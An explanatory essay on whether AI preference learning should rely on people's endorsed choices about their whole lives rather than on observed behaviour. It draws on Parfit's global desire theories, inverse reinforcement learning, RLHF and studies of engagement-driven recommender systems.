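# Learning preferences from endorsed choices about a whole life instead of observed behaviour

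## What it means to learn preferences from choices about a whole life

Preference learning is the branch of AI research that studies systems which infer what people want from data about them and act on it. Most such systems learn from what people click, watch and buy, or from quick ratings of something the system has just produced. Both kinds of data reflect people's lapses as well as their aims. For example, a system may infer that someone who cannot stop scrolling wants to keep scrolling. One proposed remedy is to learn from the choices a person would endorse about their life as a whole. The strictest version excludes all moment-to-moment behaviour from the training data.

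A woman watches short videos for two hours most nights. Someone shows her two descriptions of her next ten years, one in which her evenings stay much the same and one in which she spends them seeing friends and playing the cello. She picks the second. A video app trained on her behaviour will line up another clip tonight, and a system trained on her choice between the two descriptions presumably won't. It isn't obvious which system better represents what she wants. She may come home tired and be content with the videos, and she may mainly like to imagine herself playing the cello.

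### Kinds of preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone does. The idea comes from economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes its promise that an observer can infer a person's preferences from their choices and even measure how strong they are. In this sense, the woman's viewing history reveals a preference for videos over the cello. A stated preference is one that a person reports in answer to a question. The answer may be a choice between described options, so her pick between two decades is a stated preference.

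What people do often differs from what they say they value. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, mention people who say relationships matter more to them than income but take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. The paper doesn't conclude that behaviour is better evidence of preferences than what people say. People also leave their seat belts off while believing that life is priceless, and an economist who used that behaviour to infer how much they value their lives would get it badly wrong.

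A preference counts as endorsed only if the person has considered the alternatives and stands by the judgement. The best-known account of endorsement, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, separates the desires people find themselves with from second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this account to recommendation algorithms and illustrates it with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer, at least enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse wanting it and would rather paint. In one version, she discovers this only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in the law. An endorsement may therefore not exist until somebody asks about it, which complicates measuring it.

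*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "reflective preferences" for something close to this, and distinguishes them from stated preferences because people cannot produce them on demand. By that standard, if the woman chose thirty seconds after reading two paragraphs, she has stated a preference that she has not yet endorsed and may never endorse.

Endorsed preferences also differ from idealised ones. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists several things an AI system could align with, including a person's revealed preferences and their "informed" preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Nobody can observe informed preferences. As Gabriel points out, a designer has to infer them by applying some corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. An endorsement can be observed, because the woman thinks the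 matter over and gives her verdict, but she may be mistaken about what cello practice is like. A system must also guess what she would endorse wherever nobody has asked her.

Preferences also differ in what they are about. A momentary preference is a desire about what happens now or next, such as wanting one more video. A life-level preference is about one's whole life, or a part of it considered as a whole, such as ten years of evenings. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, called these local and global preferences. He used the example of an imagined addict whose every craving is met to argue that desire-based theories of well-being should count only global preferences.

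These distinctions are independent of each other. If the woman says at eleven at night that she would like another video, her preference is stated but momentary. If, on reflection, she approves of watching half an hour of videos after a bad day, she endorses a momentary preference. Paying for a year of cello lessons is behaviour, but it reveals a preference about a long stretch of her life. Ignoring behaviour is therefore a different policy from ignoring momentary desires, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

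### How machines learn preferences now

The woman's video app is a recommender system, which ranks items by how much it expects her to engage with them. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula of the kind that social media platforms use:

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − penalties

Here Pr is a predicted probability, dwell time is how long she is likely to stay on the item, and the penalties apply to fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Every positive term is a prediction of something she will do, and no term represents her opinion of the evening.

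Inverse reinforcement learning is a more ambitious way of inferring wants from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The central difficulty, which the paper calls degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions will make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Less trivially, a taste for videos and a wish to put off tomorrow explain the woman's nights on the sofa equally well.

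Nobody behaves optimally, so a learner also needs a mistake model, meaning a set of assumptions about when a person's words or actions fail to reflect what they want. The most common one in this field is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c rises exponentially with the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. Suppose the woman chooses between videos and the cello each evening, and picks videos on six nights out of seven. The odds are 6 to 1, so β times the difference in utility equals ln 6, or about 1.8. If β is set to 1, the learner infers that videos have about 1.8 units more utility than the cello and treats the one evening of cello as a mistake.

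If she endorses the cello, the other six evenings are the mistakes. A Boltzmann model cannot represent her choices this way for any β ≥ 0, because it allows for random errors but not errors that lean the same way every night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to Boltzmann models for roughly this reason. They argue that people depart from their best options systematically, which a noise term does not capture.

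Reinforcement learning from human feedback learns from people's comparisons instead of observed behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, declared a tie or passed. Each pair took them three to five seconds on average. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, to these choices and trained the system to score highly on it. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a ten per cent chance that the person had answered at random.

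Developers train language models by much the same recipe. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a question about who is president of South Africa. One answer is the bare name of Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source, and the human judge preferred it. The standard model of such a choice is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

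and r is the reward model's score. For two options this is the Boltzmann rule again with β set to 1. Only differences between scores affect the probability, so the comparisons never fix how good an answer is in absolute terms. Newer methods alter the machinery. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in constitutional AI, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarises it, the model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles.

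These comparisons are stated preferences. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, make the same distinction when they sort methods by the data they need. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of behaviour, while learning from human feedback needs a record of preferences. Training a system on people's judgements and leaving out their conduct is therefore not unusual. The life-level idea is unusual because it asks people to judge a whole life. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues judged a second or two of a robot's gait, against a task that someone else had set. The woman could honestly rate a thousand clips favourably without anyone asking her about the evenings those clips add up to.

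### From a choice between lives to an action

Learning preferences from endorsed choices about a whole life would keep much of this method but change its inputs. The procedure works roughly as follows.

1. Decide which data to admit. The designer has the woman's viewing history, the receipt for her cello lessons, her late-night requests for one more clip and her answer about the next ten years, and must rule on which of these count as evidence of what she wants.
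2. Elicit choices between lives. Someone has to write the descriptions and put them to her. Abdel Haq and colleagues did this with a large sample of Americans, who read pairs of completed life stories and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"
3. Check that she endorses her choice. An interviewer might point out what the cello decade leaves out, or come back in a month and ask again. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds a stage of this sort into training, with a language model that leads users through a reflective dialogue before their preferences shape an AI agent.
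4. Fit a model. The rule that scores answers can score lives: if she picks the cello in three out of four such comparisons, it gives the cello decades a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1.
5. Act on the model. At ten tonight the system has to play the next clip, hold it back, or ask her something, and her choice of decade didn't mention tonight.

Fitting the model requires deciding how to score a description of a life. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up the scores of its moments, which does little harm over two seconds. The same rule would make a decade worth the sum of its moments, and anyone who cares about how the parts of a life fit together has reason to reject that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the general problem among the limits of current methods, since a reward that depends only on the present state cannot express a preference that extends over time. A model of life-level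 preferences would have to score the description as a whole or carry some memory of what came before.

The check for endorsement matters because without it the procedure only fits a reward model to survey opinions. The decision about data matters because the woman may produce hundreds of behavioural signals a night but make a considered choice between decades perhaps once a year. If a designer pools the two and gives each data point equal weight, the choice between decades will make no visible difference.

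### Strict and weaker versions

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that if preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. Every version of the idea discussed here gives authority to the preferences people endorse about their life as a whole. The versions differ in the role they leave for observed behaviour.

The strict version excludes all behavioural data from the training set. This rules out the woman's viewing history and also the receipt for the cello lessons, although the receipt is probably decent evidence for the preference the system is meant to learn. The strict version also needs a rule against momentary requests such as "One more video", because the woman says these and a ban on behavioural data wouldn't exclude them.

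Few authors defend a view this strict, and no published system appears to have learned from endorsed life choices alone. Parfit's global theories are about what makes a life go well. They leave out a person's momentary desires because the person has already considered them in forming the global preference. Someone could accept these theories in full and still reject the strict view, using the viewing history as a clue to what the woman would globally prefer.

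The weaker versions start from the premise that revealed preferences are not sufficient for robust alignment, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports as an emerging consensus. A designer who agrees can let endorsements decide and still use behaviour, for instance to notice when to ask a question or to predict what will work. If the woman reaches for her phone as soon as she sits down, a lesson at seven is more likely to work than practising alone at ten. Behaviour might also be provisional evidence where she has expressed no view.

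Giving endorsements priority also has a technical advantage. It avoids having to convert between the scales of the two estimates, at least where the endorsement clearly covers the case. Videos led by 1.8 in the nightly choices and the cello led by 1.1 in the comparisons of decades, but subtracting one lead from the other can't settle the matter, because each scale is fixed by a different assumption about how error-prone she is in that setting.

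Compass, a system by Barua and colleagues, is a working example of a weaker version. It is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos much like the woman's evening feed. If a viewer watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests a preference for avoiding video games, and the viewer decides whether to adopt it. Compass then adds and removes clips directly. It also simulates viewing behaviour that fits what the viewer decided, in order to shift the recommendations of YouTube's own algorithm, which still learns from behaviour.

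In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used Compass and the rest used a version that waited for them to take the initiative. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, and 49.3 per cent of the content in their feeds was what they wanted to see, compared with 20.3 per cent. The trial was small, though the gap is wide. The preferences were about the feed, such as more science facts or fewer games. A viewer could state every one of them accurately and still spend two hours a night on a feed she would not choose for the next ten years.

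## The argument for leaving out momentary desires

The best-known reason for favouring the woman's ten-year preference over her nightly one comes from Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit asks what makes someone's life go best for that person. A designer could accept his answer and still use viewing histories as evidence. But if momentary desires don't matter in themselves, there is at least the start of a case for leaving them out.

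Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Parfit considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life, because if he hopes that a sick stranger will recover, and the stranger does so without his ever hearing of it, his own life hasn't improved. Such a theory still needs a way to get from thousands of desires to one verdict. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes two. We can add up all the satisfactions and frustrations in the life, or we can consider which whole life the person most wants to lead. The verdicts can differ, because someone may prefer a life in which she gets less of what she wants.

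Parfit calls a theory summative if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and takes the total as the value of the life. A global theory counts only preferences about one's life as a whole.

### The addiction case

Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug. From then on, she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Going without for more than an hour would hurt badly, but she has ample supplies, so she never has to. She would rather not be an addict and goes on regretting it, though her reasons are mild. She dislikes the thought of being addicted to anything, and she has to remember to carry the drug.

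Parfit gives no figures, but suppose this lasts for 40 years, or 14,600 mornings. Suppose also that each satisfied craving scores +5 and each day of the frustrated wish not to be addicted scores −1.

14,600 × 5 − 14,600 × 1 = 73,000 − 14,600 = +58,400

A summative theory implies that Parfit has made her life much better. The exact scores don't matter much. The total is positive whenever the craving is stronger than the wish to be rid of it, and counting that wish every day already gives it generous weight. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. A global theory reverses it, because it counts only her preference about being an addict. A summative theory would also give a high score to an app that makes people crave videos and then supplies them.

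One repair is to keep adding up desires but ignore any that the person would prefer not to have. This resembles Frankfurt's account of endorsement and excludes the cravings, but Parfit objects that it excludes too much. Someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and she would prefer not to have this desire. On Parfit's view, a sensation is painful only because the person having it wants it to stop, so if she lost the desire she would lose the pain. Because the repaired theory ignores her desire, it implies that great pain can't be bad for her.

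A more careful filter might keep a desire only if she approves of acting on it. The patient approves of taking painkillers, but the addict, who will be in agony within the hour if she abstains, probably approves of taking her injection too. Parfit allows that some other revision might work, but he turns to global theories because they are simpler.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's addiction case is possible. Parfit thinks that any experience a person wants while having it is pleasant. If the addict craves the injection, and still wants it while she is aware of having it, then by Parfit's own theory she enjoys it, even if he stipulates otherwise. The injection would then be a harmless daily pleasure, much like morning coffee, and a friend who introduces someone to coffee does her a good turn. Heathwood suspects that much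 of the case's force comes from the word "addiction".

Parfit could reply that a craving may end the moment someone gets what they craved. He says that the person in his example wants the injection when she wakes, but not that she still wants it once the needle is in. Someone who reaches for another video and feels nothing when it starts would fit his description well enough.

### Fifty good years or an endless dull life

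Parfit's other case is a choice between two lives. One lasts fifty years and is superb, full of happiness, achievement and love. The other goes on indefinitely and is barely worth living. Nothing bad happens in it, and each day brings a few small pleasures. If a day of the superb life scores 1,000 and a day of the dull life scores 1, a summative theory ranks the dull life higher once it has lasted more than 50,000 years. Parfit believes that the fifty years would be the better life, and he thinks it likely that he would prefer them whichever life he led. A global theory also ranks the fifty-year life higher.

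Heathwood points out that this last detail undermines the example. Summative theories count all of a person's desires about his life, including those about his life as a whole. If Parfit would spend the dull life wishing for the other one, he has a frustrated desire every day. If that frustration scores −2 and the day's pleasures score +1, the dull life gets worse the longer it lasts. The summative theory clearly ranks the dull life higher only if the person living it has day-to-day desires but none about his life as a whole.

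Heathwood also defends the conclusion that Parfit rejects. A life twice as long as the superb fifty years, and 95 per cent as good in each year, seems clearly better. The same change can then be repeated, doubling the length and taking another 5 per cent off the quality each time. After 135 steps, a quality of 1,000 has fallen below 1. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the dull life at the end is better than the superb life at the start. Life-level preferences don't seem to block the argument, because most people would presumably prefer each life to the one before. Someone who does so and still prefers the first life to the last has circular preferences. A global theory that accepts all of them implies that the first and last lives are each better than the other.

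The circle shows that some preference has to go, but not which one. A person could give up one of the steps in the middle, and Parfit's later work suggests a reason for doing so. Bramble (2014) explains in *Whole-Life Welfarism* that Parfit came to appeal to "the best things in life", such as the best relationships and the best creative work, and held that they have more value than any amount of what is nearly as good. The mistaken step would then be the one where these things drop out. But the view also implies that if Mozart's music makes the list and Haydn's narrowly misses it, a little Mozart is better than any quantity of Haydn. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes struck him as "crazy".

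J. M. E. McTaggart, a philosopher whom Heathwood cites, accepted the endless dull life in 1927. He thought other people were reluctant to do so because they failed to imagine very long periods and cared too little about the distant future. The last life in the sequence above would last about 2 × 10^42 years, and nobody's feelings about that deserve much trust. The addiction case is easier to imagine, so the argument for global theories depends mainly on it.

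### What a life-level preference takes into account

Parfit ignores the cravings because the addict has already considered them in forming her preference not to be an addict. If he is right, a dataset that included the cravings separately would in a sense count them twice.

In Parfit's example, the person's choice already takes account of her later cravings, because he stipulates that she knows beforehand how strong they will be, that she can always satisfy them and that the rest of her life will go on as before. The woman who chose ten years of cello evenings knew much less. The description she read may not have mentioned how tired she would be by nine o'clock. If her choice took no account of her tiredness, counting it now isn't double counting, and Parfit's reason for leaving it out doesn't apply.

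When Parfit compares the theory with its rivals, he uses a version based on what people would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts. That is a fair defence of a theory of well-being, but it is less help to a system that learns from the answers people actually give.

Even a well-informed preference may not deserve priority. Heathwood compares the addict to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. Ideally she would lose the aversion. If she can't, Heathwood thinks she does better to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the frustration, provided that the aversion is the weaker desire. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for global theories, since upbringing presumably has its strongest influence on people's ideas about how a whole life should go. A defender can require endorsement and discount the aversion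 if the woman wouldn't endorse it after asking where it came from, but some people would still endorse such an aversion.

The boundary between life-level and momentary preferences is also unclear. As a young man, Parfit hoped to become a philosopher. Heathwood remarks that few hopes are bigger, yet it wasn't a hope about his whole life. It might qualify as a preference about part of his life considered as a whole, but so might the addict's desire for this morning's injection, since she can consider that injection as a whole too. If her craving counts as global, the theory no longer excludes it. A designer could draw a line at, say, preferences about a year or more, but Parfit's argument doesn't determine where the line should go, and any line may exclude something the person endorses, such as half an hour of videos after a bad day.

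The opposite worry is that global theories leave out too much. Suppose someone has a mild headache and wants it to stop, but none of her preferences about her life as a whole is about the headache. Taken literally, a global theory implies that the headache doesn't make her life any worse.

Bramble accepts this, arguing that something is bad only if it makes somebody's life as a whole worse in some way, and that one extra short, mild headache doesn't. If someone could experience from the inside two lives that differed only by that headache, she would probably prefer neither. People rarely mind past pains that they have fully recovered from. Bramble grants that she is worse off during the headache, and that many such headaches could make her life worse.

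But headaches arrive one at a time. If no single headache makes a difference, it's hard to see how a thousand can, and if one of them does, she must care about that one and not about the one before it. Bramble discusses Dale Dorsey's alternative, on which every headache lowers lifetime well-being a little but no number of them matters as much as slight damage to a person's "global plans". Each headache then counts for something, so accepting this view means giving up the claim that only life-level preferences count.

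A defender of global theories has a simpler answer. Most people want a life with little pain in it, which gives them a reason to adopt a general policy of treating headaches, and gives anyone looking after them a reason to fetch an aspirin. This covers most practical cases, but it seems a roundabout reason to help someone who wants her current headache to stop.

### Attraction instead of scope

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, still counts both momentary and life-level desires, but argues that only desires of genuine attraction bear on well-being. He distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, which involves viewing it with some enthusiasm. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk but spending the afternoon with a depressed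 friend instead. Gosling most wanted to see the friend in the behavioural sense, because that is what he chose, but the visit had no appeal for him.

The addict's cravings may not pass this test. Some addicts feel compelled to take a drug without looking forward to it, like the man in Warren Quinn's example who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. If her cravings are like this, each one scores 0 instead of +5, and the total can't be positive. If the injections do attract her, the cravings count, and Heathwood accepts that the harmless drug benefits her even though she wishes she weren't addicted.

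Heathwood's theory also handles a case that is a problem for global theories. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. He prefers this outcome on reflection, so a theory based on his preference about his whole life seems to imply that dying was best for him, when it was plainly a sacrifice. A summative theory can explain why it was a sacrifice, since he loses all the satisfactions that the rest of his life would have held. Ordinary summative theories get the addict's case wrong, but Heathwood's version avoids both mistakes.

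The distinction also applies to life-level preferences. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. He craves them intensely, and he wants not to smoke only because he knows it is bad for him. In the behavioural sense he gets what he most wants all month, yet he is miserable. The woman's choice of the cello might be like his resolution. On Heathwood's theory, her preference counts if the cello evenings attract her, but it has no weight in itself if she merely thinks that a person like her ought to play an instrument, however long she reflected.

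Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, because people can choose things that don't attract them. This makes it harder to learn what matters from their choices. People can make such choices between lives as easily as between videos, and perhaps more easily, because they tend to think about duty and self-improvement when choosing how to spend a decade.

The theory may exclude too much. Heathwood considers a being that plays chess to win but feels no enthusiasm for winning, and he concludes that it gains nothing from a victory, just as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gained nothing from its victories. This is easy to accept for the chess player but harder to accept for a person who is calmly and firmly committed to honesty. The theory implies that she gets no benefit from living up to that commitment unless she also feels enthusiastic about it.

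### People with no view of their life as a whole

In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) argues that global desire theory is the life satisfaction theory under another name. On the life satisfaction theory, a person's well-being consists in her overall judgement of how her life is going, which surveys usually record on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant asks how anyone could make this judgement except by comparing her life with how she wants it to go overall. Both theories also treat each person as the authority on her own life. In an earlier draft, *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, Plant (2020) illustrates the appeal of this with an artist who is poor and miserable but judges that life as an accountant would be worse, and it would be presumptuous to tell the artist otherwise.

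The two theories may differ slightly. Someone can rate her life nine out of ten and still prefer a different one, because the rating compares her life with a standard and the preference compares it with another life. Plant's two objections still apply to both theories.

He calls the first whimsicality. Suppose a man who has studied philosophy decided yesterday that having done so is all that matters, and today he decides that all that matters is being King of England. If his own view determines how well off he is, his well-being has dropped from the maximum to the minimum overnight, although nothing else has changed. A natural reply is that people can't choose their convictions like this, and that only sincere ones count. Plant answers that people's well-being would then depend on convictions they wish they could lose, as with a gay man from a religious family who can't shake the belief that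 his relationships are wrong.

Requiring endorsement works better than requiring sincerity in both cases, because the would-be king hasn't considered any alternatives and the gay man wouldn't stand by his inherited belief. But it wouldn't rule out the judgment of someone who concluded, after careful reflection, that her life was going well because Paris is the capital of France. Plant thinks ruling out her judgment means giving up the idea that people are the authorities on their own lives.

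His other objection is that the theory covers too few subjects. Infants, most animals and some people with cognitive disabilities can't form a view of their life as a whole. If only such views matter, nothing can be good or bad for them, and someone who sets fire to his dog does it no harm. Plant considers four replies:

- All sentient creatures can judge their lives. This is hard to believe, since few species even recognise themselves in a mirror.
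- What matters is how a creature would judge its life if it could. Plant objects that a dog able to do this would be a different creature, and that by the same method one could ask how satisfied Mount Everest would be.
- Happiness counts for everyone, and life satisfaction counts as well for those capable of it. Plant replies that happiness would then be good for people whether or not they thought so, and they would no longer be the authorities.
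- The theory is right and the common view of infants and animals is wrong. Plant sees no independent support for the theory strong enough to justify this.

The third reply is the most promising for someone building a system rather than a theory of well-being. A designer could use life-level preferences where people have them, and comfort and momentary desires where they don't, without worrying much about whether one principle explains both. But this exception is hard to keep narrow. If an infant's wish for a pain to stop matters although she has no view of her life, an adult's wish should matter too, at least on subjects where the adult has no such view, which would include most headaches and probably how to spend many evenings.

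### Where Parfit ended up

Parfit called the global theories more plausible than the summative ones, but he didn't conclude that they were true. He considered John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could do important mathematics instead but still prefers to count. A global theory implies that counting may well be the better life for him, and Parfit thought we may be unable to accept this.

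Parfit declined to choose between the theories. He ended the appendix with a composite view, that it is good for someone to have knowledge, engage in rational activity, experience mutual love and be aware of beauty, "while strongly wanting just these things". On this view, having these things and wanting them would each have little or no value without the other. Heathwood suspects that Parfit found this view the most attractive, and notes that he never returned to the question in as much depth.

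The composite view gives less support to excluding momentary desires than the appendix's best-known argument does. On this view, ten years of cello evenings are good for the woman only if playing the cello is worthwhile and she wants to be playing while she plays. A preference for the decade as a whole doesn't guarantee that she will want to play on any particular night.

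## What observed behaviour shows about endorsed preferences, and what it hides

Even if Parfit is right that the addict's cravings add nothing to how well her life goes, it doesn't follow that a learner should ignore them. The mercury in a thermometer adds nothing to the warmth of a room, but people still use it to tell whether the room is warm. Parfit's argument is about what constitutes a person's good, while excluding behaviour from a dataset is a decision about evidence and needs a separate argument.

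Behaviour can even be evidence for the option a person rarely takes. The woman played the cello on one night out of seven last week. Suppose that people who would endorse a decade of cello evenings play on 20 per cent of nights, because they are tired and the phone is closer, while people who wouldn't endorse it play on 2 per cent. The chance of exactly one cello night in a week is then

would endorse: 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6 ≈ 0.37

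would not endorse: 7 × 0.02 × 0.98^6 ≈ 0.12

Her week is about three times as likely if she would endorse the cello than if she would not. A Boltzmann learner would infer from the same week that she prefers videos.

A learner with accurate figures of this kind can't expect to do worse by looking at more evidence, because it can ignore any that is useless. So, privacy aside, the case for excluding behaviour has to be that the figures will be wrong, and that acting on them is worse than doing without the data.

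### Opposite preferences, identical actions

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already identified the problem that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision, but some is more serious. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, even perfect data about someone who chooses by a known rule determine the reward only up to a "potential", roughly a bonus for entering a situation with a matching penalty for leaving it. The woman could love opening the app and hate closing it without acting any differently. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for one standard model of noisy choice, a learner can identify the reward by watching someone pursue it under two different rates of discounting the future.

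Such results assume that the rule connecting wants to actions is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the learner has to infer the rule as well. They model a person as a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. The learner sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour.

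Here are two accounts of the woman's evenings.

| | Videos | Reading | Cello | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | +1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the highest score available |
| Account B | −1 | 0 | +1 | Takes the lowest score available |

Both accounts predict that she will watch videos, read if her phone breaks, and play the cello if she has also finished her book. No experiment on her behaviour can show which account is correct. But a system that acts on account A should queue up another clip, and one that acts on account B should hide the phone.

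Account B sounds ridiculous, but we can't rule it out by preferring the simpler account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Flipping two signs turns a program for account A into a program for account B and adds almost nothing to its length. The same change works for any account of anybody, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible set of preferences from its exact opposite.

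A preference for simplicity also favours some bad accounts of the woman's behaviour over the one most people would believe. One of the simplest is that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. Another is that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. The believable account is that she loves the cello, she is worn out by nine, and on some nights the videos really are the better choice. It is longer because it has to specify when her choices go wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the believable account is more complex as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, and their formal results assume a reasonable programming language. The conjecture seems right, and it means a learner looking for simplicity will tend to conclude that people don't make mistakes.

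An older method has a similar bias. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Ng and Russell originally chose among the many possible rewards by requiring the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. This makes sense when the person is an expert driver, but much less when she has stayed up watching videos and wishes she had gone to bed.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. Other researchers have tried adding such assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several projects that got better results by modelling people's uncertainty or their particular shortcomings, but points out that they all treat the person's way of acting as fixed over time, which is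 a poor fit for anything habit-forming.

Answering a question is an action too, so these theorems are not a reason to discard behaviour and ask people questions instead. A woman who loves the cello and reports honestly will pick the same decade as a woman who hates it and always reports the opposite of what she wants. *Learning (meta-)preferences* makes a similar point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which the AI assumes that the person knows the true reward and is trying to maximise it. The method gives no reason to favour either what the person says or what the person does when the two conflict.

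Trusting considered answers over actions is therefore another normative assumption. It is plausible, but the theorems apply to both answers and actions. Anyone who wants to exclude only behaviour needs to show that its errors are worse than those in answers, or harder to model.

### Longer sessions with less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a video platform to the host of a party where a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away.

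In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The model works as follows:

1. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. It gets value v from each video while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of spending that time on something else.
2. After each video, the deliberate self remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it.
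3. Each video also hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". When this happens, the next video plays whatever the deliberate self would prefer.

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p), and each of these costs W. So on average

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

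net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self never opens the app. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the woman wants five videos a night. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average videos watched | Net value to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
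| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The user's viewing doubles while its value to her falls to zero, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with a net value of zero.

Suppose instead that the platform improves its videos, so that q rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0. She again watches ten videos on average, but this time the net value is 10. Average viewing is the same in both cases, so a platform that tracks only this number can't tell which change it has made. The platform in the model fails even though it is meant to make its users happy, because it assumes they want whatever they watch.

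Observed behaviour can misrepresent people's preferences even when they aren't acting on impulse. For example, a viewer who deliberately watches cello tutorials will spend longer on one that spreads a single lesson over ten clips than on a good short one.

In this model, behaviour can still be a good guide to a user's welfare, and moreish videos can be good for her. If v also rises by 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, the net value in this example peaks at about 6.5 when p is roughly 0.55. Making the videos less moreish than that would leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising their welfare.

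The paper assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks her deliberate self is a killjoy could accept both equations and conclude instead that her less deliberate preferences are the real ones. Defenders of life-level preferences believe something close to the paper's assumption, but wanting to watch five videos tonight is still a momentary preference, even if it is deliberate.

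In the model, only the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a user who stops opening it reveals something about her considered preferences. A ban on all behavioural data would remove session lengths, which are poor evidence of what she would endorse, but it would also remove good evidence, such as her decision to delete the app.

### What people do and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far observed behaviour differs from endorsed preferences among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to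 be shown tweets like each one.

Overall, participants preferred the algorithm's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. These differences in preference are small, but they suggest that engagement is a mediocre guide to what people want in general and a misleading one about politics.

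Both feeds in the comparison also relied on behaviour. People build the list of accounts they follow by clicking, so the feed that did better on politics was based on earlier, more deliberate clicks.

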